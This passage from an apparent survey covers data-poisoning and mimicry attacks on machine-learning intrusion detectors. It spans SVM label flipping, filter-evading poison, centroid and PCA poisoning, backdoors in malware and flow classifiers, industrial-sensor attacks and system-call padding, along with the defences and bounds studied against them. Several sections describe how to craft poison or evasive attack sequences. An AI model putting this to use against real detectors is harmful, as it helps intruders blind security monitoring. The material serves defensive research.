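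yₛ(Σ αⱼyⱼκ(xⱼ, xₛ) + b) = 1,

and the weights must also satisfy Σ αⱼyⱼ = 0. When the poison item c moves slightly, κ(x_c, xₛ) changes, so b and the weights of the margin support vectors must change too if the equations are to hold. With m such vectors, this gives m + 1 linear equations for m + 1 unknown changes. Their solution shows how the score of every validation item changes, and adding up the effects on the hinge loss gives the gradient.

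The attack starts from a copy of a genuine item with its label flipped. It then repeatedly updates the SVM, computes the gradient, and moves the item a short distance along it, stopping when the loss hardly increases any more. Each move must be short because the equations hold only while the same items remain on the margin. The gradient is proportional to α_c, the poison item's weight, so the attack stalls if the item stops being a support vector.

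Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, using a linear kernel and 100 training images. In their example runs, a single poison image raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%. However, one image was 1% of this small training set, the results varied widely between runs, and the attacker knew all the training data.

With a linear kernel, the damage can keep growing as the poison item moves away from the genuine data, so Biggio and colleagues had to limit how far the item could move. Such poison tends to end up at the edge of the permitted range, where a defender can easily find it.

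### Flipping chosen labels

Some attackers can change labels but not the items themselves. For instance, a member of a collaborative spam filter can report harmless messages as spam. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022; first published in a journal in 2015) considers an attacker who may flip at most L training labels. Choosing the best L labels to flip is again NP-hard, and the paper compares four approximate methods.

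One of these methods, alfa, alternates between fitting an SVM and choosing the label flips that make it differ most from the original SVM. Another, alfa-tilt, is designed to rotate the boundary. It favours items that the clean SVM classifies with confidence, which have weight zero. Once flipped, these items are likely to become support vectors and pull the boundary towards them. A third method, correlated clusters, builds groups of flips that work well together. It was the most damaging method in several tests, but it takes much longer to run.

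On artificial data with a curved boundary, flipping 10% of 200 labels raised the error of an SVM with a Gaussian kernel from 2.5% to 21.75%. Xiao and colleagues also used five real data sets, none of them from computer security, with 500 training items each. Flipping 20% of the labels with the four methods raised the error to almost 50% in the worst cases, while the error with random flips barely reached 30%. The Gaussian kernel gave no protection. Theory links bounded kernels like this one to robustness against changes to the features, but a flexible boundary can be easier to distort with wrong labels.

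Label-flipping attacks also work against some SVMs designed for noisy labels. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) succeeded by choosing which labels to flip, even against robustly trained learners.

### Filtering the training data

A defender can try to remove the poison before training. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) assumes that the defender can check a small part of the data by hand. The defender fits an outlier detector to the checked items of each class, then discards any new training item that lies too far from the checked items with the same label. The attacker in the paper knows the classifier and its training data but does not account for the filter.

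Laishram and Phoha (2016) propose Curie, a filter that needs no trusted data. Their attacker also has full knowledge of the SVM and uses the 2012 gradient attack. Curie relies on the fact that an item with a flipped label often resembles items of the other class. It first clusters the data by features alone, using DBSCAN. It then adds the label as an extra feature, multiplied by a large weight ω, measures each item's average squared distance to others in its cluster, and removes items with unusually large distances.

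The table gives test errors for both filters. Paudice and colleagues' figures are for a linear classifier similar to an SVM and a filter that uses the distance to the nearest of 20 sampled trusted items.

| Data and attack | Poison added | Clean | Poisoned, no filter | Poisoned, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails, gradient attack (Paudice) | 20% | 11.2% | 19.5% | 11.6% |
| Spam emails, random label flips (Paudice) | 20% | 11.2% | 18.0% | 14.9% |
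| Digits 1 and 7, gradient attack (Paudice) | 20% | 3.7% | 39.1% | 7.0% |
| Digits 0 and 1, gradient attack (Curie) | 5% | 0.8% | 14.9% | 1.0% |

On the spam data, the gradient attack did more damage than random label flips without the filter, but less with it. The flipped emails were real emails and lay closer to the correctly labeled emails in their new class than the gradient attack's points did, so the filter missed more of them.

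Curie's result depends on the weight ω. With 2% poison, the SVM was 95.7% accurate without a filter and 99.2% accurate with ω between 1,000 and 5,000. Its accuracy was 94.8% at ω = 1 and 91.7% at ω = 10,000, so filtering with a badly chosen weight was worse than not filtering.

An attacker who knows how Curie works could also exploit its dependence on clusters. If a share p of a cluster has flipped labels, the extra feature adds (1 − p)ω² to the average squared distance of a flipped item and pω² to that of a correct one. At p = 5%, flipped and correct items are easy to tell apart, but at p = 50% the feature adds the same amount to both. In a tight cluster of only poisoned items with the same label, the feature adds nothing, so the items look normal. Laishram and Phoha left open whether an attacker could evade the filter and poison the SVM at the same time.

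DBSCAN can also serve as a filter by itself. It treats an item as a core point if more than a set number of others lie within a radius r, and joins core points into a cluster if they are within r of each other. Ding, Yang and Huang (2020), in *Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks*, run it on each class separately and keep only the largest cluster. They prove that this cluster contains exactly the clean data if the clean data is dense enough and all the poison lies more than a distance δ from the region the clean data comes from.

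The proof therefore does not cover an attacker who places points inside or close to the normal region. An attacker who can get within r of the clean data could add a chain of small clumps, each within r of the next, and DBSCAN would join the whole chain to the largest cluster. Items with flipped labels meet the proof's condition when a wide gap separates the classes, but not in intrusion data where many malicious and harmless samples are identical.

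The proof also requires an amount of clean data that grows exponentially with the data's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which it varies. If the clean region is ten times as wide as δ, each extra dimension multiplies the required amount by more than 100. Ding and colleagues consider this bound overly conservative. In their tests with 4% to 10% poison, DBSCAN kept accuracy more stable than four other filters and an SVM with a bounded loss did. However, they set r using the true number of poison items, which a defender would not know. Also, other researchers had designed the main attack to get past those four filters, not DBSCAN.

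### Poison designed to pass the filter

That attack comes from Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. They tested five filters, which remove items that

- lie far from their class centre;
- lie far from it along the line between the two centres;
- have a high training loss;
- do not fit the main directions of variation in the data; or
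- lie far from their fifth-nearest neighbour.

None of the earlier attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past these filters, but their own attacks did, partly by placing many copies of the poison at the same point. This defeats the nearest-neighbour filter, just as a few similar attack readings misled the nearest-neighbour detector on the water-treatment data. For a two-class SVM, they prove that an attacker can do just as well by repeating only two distinct poison items, one for each class.

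Copies do not help much against filters based on class centres, because a few items can barely move the centres. For these filters, the attacker adds the filter's limits to the optimisation as constraints. In one of the attacks, the attacker also avoids most of the two-level problem by first choosing a bad model for the defender to learn. The attacker gets this model by training on the clean data plus test items with flipped labels, then looks for two permitted poison items, and a number of copies of each, that make the bad model the optimal solution of the defender's training. The poison can have a low loss under this model and so pass a filter that checks the loss.

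On a set of 4,137 emails from the company Enron, 3% poison (about 124 emails) raised a linear SVM's error from 3% to 24%, whichever of the five filters the defender used. On film reviews from the website IMDB, the error rose from 12% to 29%. The attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. Only automatic filters checked the poison, and a person reading the emails might have noticed strange combinations of words. Koh and colleagues also found that stronger regularisation (a smaller C) can make the attack more damaging. It limits the influence of any single item, but makes the SVM less able to fit the poison without changing its decisions elsewhere.

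### Bounds on the damage after filtering

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculate an upper limit on the damage that poisoned data can do if it passes a given filter. Testing more attacks cannot establish such a limit, because a more damaging attack may remain untested. The paper's filter accepts a training example only if it lies within a sphere around the centre of its class and within a slab, which restricts its position along the line between the two class centres.

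Suppose that the attacker adds εn poison items to n clean ones, and take any model θ. The defender's SVM minimises the total loss, so its total loss cannot exceed that of θ on the same data. Its loss on the clean items alone cannot exceed its total loss, because no item has a negative loss. It follows that

clean loss of the SVM ≤ clean loss of θ + ε × (highest loss that θ has on any item the filter accepts),

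where both clean losses are averages per item. If some θ has a clean loss of 0.03 and a loss of at most 0.2 on every acceptable item, then 30% poison cannot push the SVM's clean loss above 0.09. An algorithm searches for the θ that gives the lowest limit, and produces a candidate attack along the way. If the attack does nearly as much damage as the limit allows, the limit is tight.

The limit is approximate because it assumes that the loss on new data is close to the loss on the clean training data, and that the filter does not remove clean items that matter. Calculating it also requires the clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for comparing defences at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a deployed system.

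The first experiments gave the filter the true class centres. For the digits 1 and 7 with 30% poison, the upper bound on the error was 7%, and no attack tried exceeded 4%. On the IMDB reviews, just 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews have 89,527 word features, many of them irrelevant, while a digit has 784 pixels. The attacker therefore has far more room inside the sphere and slab that the filter accepts. Detectors that use byte pairs, with 65,536 features, may have the same problem.

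A real defender must estimate the centres from data that may contain poison. The digits remained safe with up to 5% poison, but 30% poison raised the error from 1% to 40%. The poison moved the centres, which rotated the slab and let the attacker place points far outside the original limits. Trusted data of the kind that Paudice and colleagues use would prevent this, but the IMDB result shows that even a filter with the correct centres can fail.

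### The difficulty of fitting around the poison

Another approach is to choose which items to ignore during training. Ding and colleagues study the simplest version, the hard-margin one-class SVM with outliers, which discards z of n points so that a hyperplane separates the rest from the origin with the widest possible margin. They prove that this problem is NP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP.

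The proof translates a standard logic problem, 3-SAT, into this one. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each with three terms. Each variable becomes a pair of points on opposite sides of the origin. No hyperplane can separate both from the origin, so the algorithm must discard one point of each pair, and the one it keeps sets the variable to true or false. Each clause becomes another point, which fits outside the widest margin only if at least one of the clause's terms is true. An algorithm that always found the widest margin could therefore solve 3-SAT.

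They also show that the problem has no fully polynomial approximation scheme unless P = NP. Such a scheme would find a margin of at least (1 − ε) times the best one, for any ε, in time polynomial in both the size of the data and 1/ε. Ding and colleagues describe this as ruling out a polynomial-time approximation for any given ε, but their construction does not prove this. With 99 variables, the margins for solvable and unsolvable lists of clauses differ by less than 0.2%, so the proof does not exclude an efficient algorithm that always gets within, say, 10% of the best margin.

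The result also concerns the worst case. The constructed data has one more dimension than the logic problem has variables, and the number of outliers grows with the number of variables. If the number of outliers is small and fixed, an algorithm can try every possible choice of outliers in polynomial time. Heuristics like the eta one-class SVM may work well on real data, but without a guarantee. The RSVM avoids the difficulty by solving an easier, convex problem, which does not guarantee the widest margin after the poison is removed. Even a perfect solution to the original problem might not give an accurate detector, because the z points that limit the margin most may be genuine.

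Other methods reduce the influence of suspicious items without removing them. In *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2020) multiply each item's penalty C by a weight, which limits how strongly the item can affect the boundary. The weight depends on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from the item, and on whether that growth is more typical of clean or poisoned data. They report that this lowered error rates by 10% on average. The method needs an estimate of what poisoned data looks like, so it may fail against an attack the defender did not anticipate.

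### Targeted poisoning and backdoors

Steinhardt and colleagues' limits and most of these tests concern average error, which many attackers have no reason to raise. An intruder may only want a detector to miss one kind of attack. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) shows how little this can affect overall accuracy. Changing 48 labels from "truck" to "car", 0.5% of the training set, made a vehicle-sound classifier mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up only about 3% of the data, so the 48 labels were roughly a sixth of all the truck labels. Misclassifying every example of a class that makes up a share β of the data lowers accuracy by at most β. In the cleaned version of CIC-IDS2017, web attacks are so rare that a detector could miss all of them and lose less than 0.01 percentage points of accuracy.

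A backdoor is harder still to notice, because the model makes the attacker's chosen mistake only when an input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports working backdoors after changes to as little as 0.001% of the training data, or ten flows in a million. Changing a single feature could be enough, especially a feature that measures time, and the backdoors did not reduce performance on clean data. To find the trigger, the defender trains a second model to imitate the first and compares how the two respond to changes in each feature. Fine-pruning, which removes the parts of a neural network that clean data hardly uses and then briefly retrains the network, made the backdoors much less effective but did not always eliminate them. The tests covered one data set and one family of models, which did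 not include SVMs.

In a clean-label attack, every poison item has the correct label, so checking labels does not reveal the attack. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) describes the usual procedure against malware detectors. The attacker finds the features that most influence a detector, sets some of them to chosen values in harmless programs, and gets these programs into the training data. The detector learns to associate those values with harmless software, and the attacker then sets the same values in malware. *RAMP* (2026) cites earlier evidence that such attacks work better when the harmless programs resemble malware.

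Adding more poison can make an attack less successful. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) found this in some tests of clean-label backdoors on malware classifiers combined with systems that flag samples unlike the training data. Because the flagging systems had to distinguish many poison samples, they learned to place programs with the trigger farther from the centre of the harmless ones.

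An attacker may also be able to influence the labels without access to the training data. Many malware detectors train on labels from antivirus software, and *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) uses 241,070 Windows programs to study attacks that exploit disagreements between the detectors and the antivirus software. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) considers malware that is altered to evade one detector, then labelled by another classifier for use in training. If that classifier recognises all of the altered malware, the next detector learns from the samples to catch malware altered in this way, but if it recognises none, every sample enters the training data labelled as harmless.

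## Detectors that keep retraining on live data

Normal activity changes over time. Network traffic varies with the hour of the day, and system calls depend on which applications are running, so a model fitted once goes out of date. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of two data sets from the same industrial testbed at different times. The process had drifted so much that a detector trained on the older data was useless on the newer data. The usual remedy is to retrain on recent activity. Nobody can check all of this data by hand, so the detector typically learns from whatever it has just accepted as normal.

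An attacker can exploit retraining gradually. The first poisoned point only has to fall within what the current model classifies as normal. Once the detector has retrained on it, the boundary lies a little closer to the planned attack, so the next poisoned point can be placed a little closer too.

### The centroid detector

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) calculate how far poisoning can shift a very simple detector often used in intrusion detection systems. The detector stores the mean c of its training items, called the centroid, and raises an alarm for any item x with ‖x − c‖ > r, where r is a fixed radius. A kernel can turn the sphere of radius r around c into a more complicated region of the original feature space, as it does for the boundary of a one-class SVM.

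The detector recalculates the centre after every item it accepts and ignores the items it rejects. The radius stays the same, because a rule for updating it would give the attacker something else to poison.

The attacker wants the detector to accept an attack A that lies outside the sphere. They can only add data, but they know the detector's algorithm and its current centre. Kloft and Laskov consider this knowledge realistic, because an attacker who records traffic to the same server gets roughly the same training data. The best poison item lies on the line from the centre to A, at the surface of the sphere. The detector would reject anything farther out, and an item anywhere else in the sphere would move the centre less toward A.

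The relative displacement measures the attacker's progress after i steps:

Dᵢ = (cᵢ − c₀)·a / r,

where c₀ is the original centre and a is the vector of length 1 that points from c₀ to A. It counts only movement towards the attack, in units of the radius. If A is three radii from the original centre, the centre has to move two radii before A is inside the sphere, so the attacker needs a displacement of 2.

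### How far poison can move the centre

Suppose first that the detector never discards an item and that all new items come from the attacker. With n clean items to begin with, the k-th poison item is one of n + k, and it moves the centre by r/(n + k). The total displacement is

Dᵢ = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

To reach a displacement D, the attacker therefore needs at least n(e^D − 1) items. With n = 1,000 and D = 2, that is at least 6,389. Each further radius of displacement multiplies the total amount of data by about 2.7. Nelson and Joseph had already shown in 2006 that the attacker's effort grows exponentially in this case. However, the detector becomes slow to follow genuine changes, which defeats the purpose of retraining. After a million items, a new item moves the centre by only a millionth of the distance between them.

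A detector that keeps a fixed number of items, n, can go on adapting. The simplest version removes one item's worth of the current mean whenever it adds a new item:

cᵢ₊₁ = cᵢ + (xᵢ − cᵢ)/n.

Each poison item now moves the centre by r/n, however many came before it, so Dᵢ = i/n. In the same example, 2,000 items are enough. The expected result is the same if the detector removes a random item each time.

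Removing the oldest item helps the attacker even more, because the genuine items leave before any of the poison does. During the first n replacements, the removed items lie on average at the original centre, so each replacement moves the centre by (Dᵢ + 1)/n radii instead of 1/n. The displacement reaches 2 radii after only about 1,160 items.

A detector could instead remove the stored item nearest to the new one, which should keep the stored data varied. Kloft and Laskov simulated this rule with 100 stored items and an attacker who placed each poison item at the most effective permitted position. The displacement still grew in proportion to the number of poison items. With two features, it was comparable to that of a detector that discards nothing, but with many features it grew faster than i/n.

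### When genuine traffic keeps arriving

An attacker rarely controls all the new data. Suppose that each new item is poison with probability ν and genuine otherwise, and that the genuine items have their mean at the original centre. A poison item moves the centre forward by 1/n radii. A genuine item moves it back by Dᵢ/n on average, so the pull grows as the centre moves away. The expected displacement follows

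E(Dᵢ₊₁) = E(Dᵢ) + (1/n)[ν − (1 − ν)E(Dᵢ)].

It stops growing when the bracket is zero, which gives the limit ν/(1 − ν). If the attacker supplies 5% of the data, the limit is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053 radii, however long the attack continues.

An attack at distance ‖A − c₀‖ needs a displacement of ‖A − c₀‖/r − 1. In expectation, poisoning therefore fails if

‖A − c₀‖ > r/(1 − ν).

Kloft and Laskov's paper prints the corresponding inequality backwards, which would mean that nearby attacks fail and distant ones succeed. To reach a displacement D, the attacker must supply at least D/(1 + D) of the data, or D poison items for every genuine one. For the attack at three radii, the attacker must supply at least two thirds of all the data.

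These limits apply to the centre's average position, and random variation can temporarily move it further. With 1,000 stored items and 5% poison, Kloft and Laskov's bound on the variance allows a standard deviation of up to about 0.024 radii, nearly half the limit. Storing more items reduces these fluctuations but makes the detector slower to adapt.

The calculation also assumes that genuine items always come from the same distribution, but a detector would not need to retrain if that were true. If normal activity drifts towards the attack, the genuine items no longer pull the centre all the way back, and the attacker needs to supply a smaller share of the items.

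### Halting when false alarms increase

As the centre moves, some genuine items on the far side fall outside the sphere. The detector rejects them, so they stop pulling the centre back and the poisoning speeds up. Kloft and Laskov add a safeguard: if the false positive rate on genuine items exceeds a limit α, the detector assumes that it is under attack and returns to a safe earlier state. If the genuine data is also symmetric along the direction of the attack, then

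E(Dᵢ) ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

With 5% poison and α = 0.5%, the limit is about 0.058 radii, slightly above the limit of 0.053 when the detector accepts every genuine item.

The safeguard requires an estimate of the false positive rate, so someone has to know which alarms are false. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new data for a period such as 24 hours and letting the detector learn from it only after checking the rate. In their tests, they measured the rate on 500 harmless requests they had set aside. An operator would have to renew such a set as normal activity changes. If α is too low, the safeguard will block updates most of the time.

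### Tests on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested their results on requests to web servers recorded over ten days at the Fraunhofer Institute FIRST in Berlin. They drew 2,950 of the 145,069 requests at random and added 69 attack instances from 20 exploits in Metasploit, a security testing toolkit. The detector represented each request by its three-byte n-grams.

In the first test, the attacker controlled all new data and the detector removed the nearest stored item. With 250 training requests, the attacker had to add between 5 and 88 poisoned requests (2% to 35% of the training set's size) to get an exploit accepted.

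To test an attacker who controls only part of the traffic, Kloft and Laskov trained the detector on 1,000 requests and set the radius for a false positive rate of 0.1%. The exploits lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the boundary, much closer than in the example with three radii. For these distances, the formula D/(1 + D) gives the share of traffic the attacker must control as between 5.5% and 15.2%. Simulated attacks agreed well with these figures. Poisoning failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16% for the farthest exploit, and the corresponding shares for the nearest were 4.5% and 6%.

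Poisoning the detector is harder on busier sites. An attacker would need only 58 to 179 poison requests a day against a server that receives 1,000 genuine requests a day, but at least 580,000 against one that receives ten million. The simulations drew their genuine requests repeatedly from a pool of 500, so they did not test what happens when normal traffic drifts.

The attacker also has to turn the ideal poison item into a real request. Many combinations of n-gram frequencies do not correspond to any string of bytes, and finding the closest string is NP-hard. Kloft and Laskov approximated it by joining pieces of ordinary requests in suitable proportions. An attacker can put the result in a part of the request that the server ignores. But the requests become long, which could make them conspicuous.

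Attackers can use the same idea against detectors with less regular boundaries. *Chronic Poisoning against Machine Learning Based IDSs Using Edge Pattern Detection* describes an algorithm that generates items close to the abnormal data but still accepted as normal by current classifiers. Retraining on these items makes the model drift and significantly reduces its performance.

### Poisoning a network-wide detector

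Some detectors monitor a whole network at once. Each item lists the traffic volume on every link during one short interval. These volumes tend to rise and fall together, so a few directions can describe most normal variation. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds these directions, which are the ones in which the data varies most. The detector raises an alarm if too much of a new item lies outside them. A denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic, normally stands out because it adds volume only to the links along its route.

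*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studies how to poison this detector and how to defend it. The attacker sends extra traffic, called chaff, along the route of the planned attack while the detector collects training data. Varying the volume of chaff increases the variance in the direction of the attack. A constant amount would have little effect, because PCA subtracts each link's mean volume. With enough variable chaff, PCA includes much of the attack direction in its model of normal traffic, and the later flood no longer stands out.

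In early tests, the detector missed 4% of attacks after training on clean data. Chaff that increased traffic on the affected links by an average of 4% doubled this rate, and a 10% increase raised it to 24%. Including more directions in the normal model did not help.

An attacker with more time can use less chaff. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* examines this trade-off with "Boiling Frog" attacks, which increase the chaff slowly over several rounds of retraining. Increasing the volume by 5% each week gave the attacker a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks. Each week's model had already trained on some of the earlier chaff, so the next increase looked less unusual.

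The defence replaces PCA with a method from robust statistics whose measure of spread cannot be dominated by a few large bursts of chaff. The new detector resisted the poisoning and had a significantly lower false positive rate than the original when both were poisoned. Like the median, this measure gives no guarantee once more than half the intervals contain chaff, and an attacker who can send traffic along the route for weeks may be able to exceed that share.

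### Cleaning training data by vote

The attacks on PCA succeed because one model learns from all the traffic. Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, in *Casting out Demons*, instead train many small models, each on a short period of traffic, and use them to clean the data for the final detector. They assume that a particular attack usually appears for only a short time, so most of the small models will not have learned it.

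Their test used 500 hours of traffic from three servers, about four million packets. They split the first 300 hours into 100 three-hour slices and trained a "micro-model" on each. Each micro-model then classified every packet from the next 100 hours. They left a packet out of the final detector's training data if the share of micro-models that flagged it exceeded a threshold V. The last 100 hours served as the test set.

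Cretu and colleagues applied this to Payl and Anagram, two detectors that model packet contents. Payl uses byte frequencies, and Anagram uses longer n-grams. Both rates in the table are per packet.

| Server | Detector | Detection, uncleaned | Detection, cleaned | False positives, uncleaned | False positives, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| www1 | Anagram | 0% | 100% | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| www | Anagram | 0% | 100% | 0.01% | 0.34% |
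| lists | Anagram | 0% | 100% | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| www1 | Payl | 0% | 76.8% | 0.84% | 6.64% |
| www | Payl | 40% | 61% | 6.02% | 10.43% |
| lists | Payl | 64.2% | 86.5% | 64.14% | 2.40% |

Without cleaning, Anagram detected nothing because the same attacks were in its training data. Using the signature system Snort to account for known attacks raised its detection rate to only 17–20%. Even with cleaned data, Payl missed some attacks because their byte frequencies resembled those of normal traffic.

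The perfect detection rates are less impressive than they look, because the attack packets came from just four attacks on forum software and Cretu and colleagues chose V to give the best detection. Anagram would also raise about 775 false alarms for the 99 attack packets on the busiest server, even at a false positive rate of 0.10%. Cretu and colleagues propose sending suspicious packets to a slower, closely monitored copy of the server, which checks whether each one is an attack.

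An attacker can defeat the vote by keeping an attack in the traffic long enough to reach most slices. When Cretu and colleagues put one of the attacks into every slice and into the data for the final model, Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%. They had set V to 0.35, so if all 100 votes count equally, an attack stays in the training data only when at least 65 micro-models accept it. The attack must appear in at least 65 slices, but it may need very few packets in each. A limit on the attacker's share of traffic, which protects the centroid detector, would not stop this.

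Changing the attack each time did not work. Cretu and colleagues added 20 different variants of malicious code to every slice and another 100 to the data for the final model. All the micro-models flagged those 100, because each variant consisted mostly of n-grams the models had not learned.

To counter persistent attacks, they suggest that sites share models of the traffic they have removed. If one site has learned an attack as normal, another may have recognised it as abnormal. They treated the three servers as separate sites and poisoned each in turn with each of the four attacks, keeping the others clean. Poisoning reduced the average detection rate to 45–52%, and two methods of using the shared models each restored it to 100%. Deleting every n-gram that also occurred in another site's abnormal model took less than 30 seconds, but roughly doubled the false positive rate because some of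 those n-grams were harmless. Checking the training packets against the abnormal models and retraining took 11 to 33 minutes and kept the false positive rate at 0.10–0.26%.

Sharing fails if the attacker poisons all the sites at once. A dishonest member could also label ordinary traffic as abnormal and cause false alarms elsewhere.

*Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating*, by Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, studies detectors that calibrate and update themselves without an operator. Kloft and Laskov point out a weakness in using old micro-models to clean the data for new ones. An attacker who knows the current micro-models can send items that all of them accept. The next micro-model will learn from these items, so the vote among micro-models does not protect against this gradual attack.

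### Retrained detectors in industrial plants

In an industrial control system, computers read sensors and operate pumps and valves. Kravchik and colleagues poison a detector that uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and then reconstructs its input, to learn the normal behaviour of such a system. The detector raises an alarm if the reconstruction error stays above a threshold for a set time. It retrains regularly on new readings that raised no alarm, together with some older training data.

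The attacker controls a single sensor and knows the detector completely. For example, the attacker may want a full water tank to appear nearly empty, so that the controller keeps filling it until it overflows. The controller and the detector receive the same false readings. Before the real attack, the attacker sends a series of milder false readings to retrain the autoencoder. These readings must not raise an alarm, and the retrained detector must still accept normal data, because a sudden rise in false alarms could reveal the attack.

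As with an SVM trained once, the attacker can calculate how a change in the poison affects the trained model. For a neural network, the attacker does this by retracing the training steps backwards, a method called back-gradient optimisation. Kravchik and colleagues also try a much simpler method, interpolation, in which the attacker starts from normal readings and moves halfway towards the planned attack. If that raises an alarm, the attacker tries a smaller step. Otherwise the detector retrains on the new readings, and the attacker continues from there.

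The researchers simulated seven attacks with data from SWaT, a small water-treatment plant built for research. Interpolation succeeded for six of the attacks, whether the autoencoder processed sequences of 2, 10, 20 or 30 time points. These six needed 1 to 11 poison samples with sequences of 2, and 5 to 39 with sequences of 30. Each sample was a whole series of readings. The seventh attack succeeded only with sequences of 2. Back-gradient optimisation worked better than interpolation on artificial signals but failed more often on the SWaT data.

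One sensor is enough because the attacker supplies all its readings during the poisoning, so only the older data in the training set counteracts the poison. In the centroid model, by contrast, new genuine items limit the displacement by pulling the centre back.

A real plant also reacts to false readings, which makes poisoning harder. Kravchik and colleagues tested this on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant. In one attack, a sensor gave falsely high readings of the liquid flowing out of a vessel for almost three hours, and the controller closed a valve to compensate. When the false readings stopped, the valve opened again and flooded the next vessel, and the safety system shut down the plant. Poisoned readings can trigger such a shutdown too early, so the attacker needed two more models, one to predict how the plant would respond and another to predict whether it would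 shut down.

Without poison, the four attacks in this simulation caused between 73 and 349 alerts. After 4 to 11 poison samples, three of them caused none, and the fourth caused alerts only just before the shutdown, too late for an operator to act.

The attacks depended on detailed knowledge of the detector. Kravchik and colleagues designed poison for an autoencoder and tested it 70 times on a different kind of neural network, using artificial signals. The poison reduced the second detector's error but never enough to hide the attack.

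A stricter threshold makes poisoning harder. At the default threshold of 0.2, two of the SWaT attacks needed only one or two poison samples for every sequence length, whereas at 0.1 one of them usually failed. The threshold could go as low as 0.05 on the SWaT data without causing false positives. Longer sequences also helped, and increasing the length from 1 to 40 time points reduced the detector's F1 score only from 0.846 to 0.824.

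Kravchik and colleagues also combined a detector that used sequences of 2 time points with one that used 22, and raised an alarm if either detector did. On artificial signals, the larger of two attacks needed 8 poison samples against the first detector alone and 5 against the second, but 62 against both together.

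## Disguising an attack as normal activity

A mimicry attack requires a good idea of what the detector has learned as normal, but not access to the training data. Researchers first studied these attacks against detectors that monitor a program's system calls and later against detectors that count the bytes in network packets.

### Sequences of system calls

Stide, a detector from the University of New Mexico, is trained on the system calls that a program makes in normal use. It slides a window, usually six calls long, along them and stores every sequence in a database. Later, it counts mismatches, which are sequences missing from the database, and raises an alarm if too many occur close together. A related system, pH, also slows the program down, doubling the delay with each mismatch among the last 128 calls.

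Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, assume that the attacker knows how the detector works and roughly what its database contains. Knowing the database's rough contents is plausible because system programs behave much the same on similarly configured machines. They also assume that the attacker can take over a program without making a system call. This is often possible because a buffer overflow attack only changes which instructions the program runs next. The detector can react only to what the attacker does after the takeover.

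Let A be the set of call sequences that the detector accepts, and M the set of sequences that achieve the attacker's goal. An undetected attack exists exactly when the two sets overlap:

A ∩ M ≠ ∅.

M is large because an attacker can pad an attack with calls that have no effect, such as an attempt to open a file that does not exist. The call fails, but the detectors that Wagner and Soto knew of ignored the results of calls. They found that an attacker can neutralise nearly every Linux system call in this way, usually by giving it an invalid argument. If N is the set of usable padding calls and N* stands for any number of them in any order, an attack with calls m₁, m₂, …, mₖ has the variants

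N* m₁ N* m₂ N* … N* mₖ N*.

Each set can be represented as a finite automaton, a network of states with permitted steps between them. For A, each state is the last five calls, and the automaton permits another call if the resulting sequence of six is in the database. A program can combine the two automata and search for a path that both accept. This took less than a second in Wagner and Soto's experiments.

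They trained pH on two days of file downloads from an FTP server, wuftpd, and chose an existing attack script more or less at random. Once the script controls the server, it makes 15 system calls to gain administrator rights, escape the directory that confines the server, and start a command shell. pH detected the original script. Merging nine repeated calls into one and adding padding did not prevent detection, because three of the remaining calls, including the one that starts the shell, could not occur without a mismatch.

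Wagner and Soto then changed the attack by hand. The new version uses eight calls to add an administrator account to the password file instead of starting a shell. Their program added 127 padding calls, producing a 135-call sequence that causes no mismatches, so lowering the alarm threshold would not detect it. They checked the sequence against the database but did not build a working exploit or run it on a protected machine. They also tested only one attack on one program and did not measure how accurately an attacker could predict another machine's database.

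### Blind spots of a fixed window

The fixed length of the window gives the attacker some room to disguise an attack. Suppose the training data contains the sequences "open, read, close" and "read, close, write", but never "open, read, close, write". A window of four calls can detect the longer sequence, but a window of three cannot, because both of the sequence's three-call parts are in the training data. Tan and Maxion (2002), in *Why 6?*, call such a sequence a minimal foreign sequence, meaning one that never occurs in the training data although all its shorter parts do.

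Tan and Maxion inserted minimal foreign sequences of 2 to 9 items into artificial data and ran stide with windows of 2 to 15 items. Stide detected a sequence only if the window was at least as long as the sequence. They also ran a detector that estimates the probability of each item from the items before it. That detector found the sequences at every window length, because Tan and Maxion had built them from rare parts. An attacker could try to use common parts instead.

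The experiment showed why earlier tests of stide had needed a window of six. In one recorded attack, the shortest minimal foreign sequence had six calls (fork, connect, close, close, connect, open), while every other recording in that data set had one that was only two calls long. Without that recording, a window of two would have been enough. Tan and Maxion add that the six calls may have been normal activity missing from the training data and unrelated to the attack.

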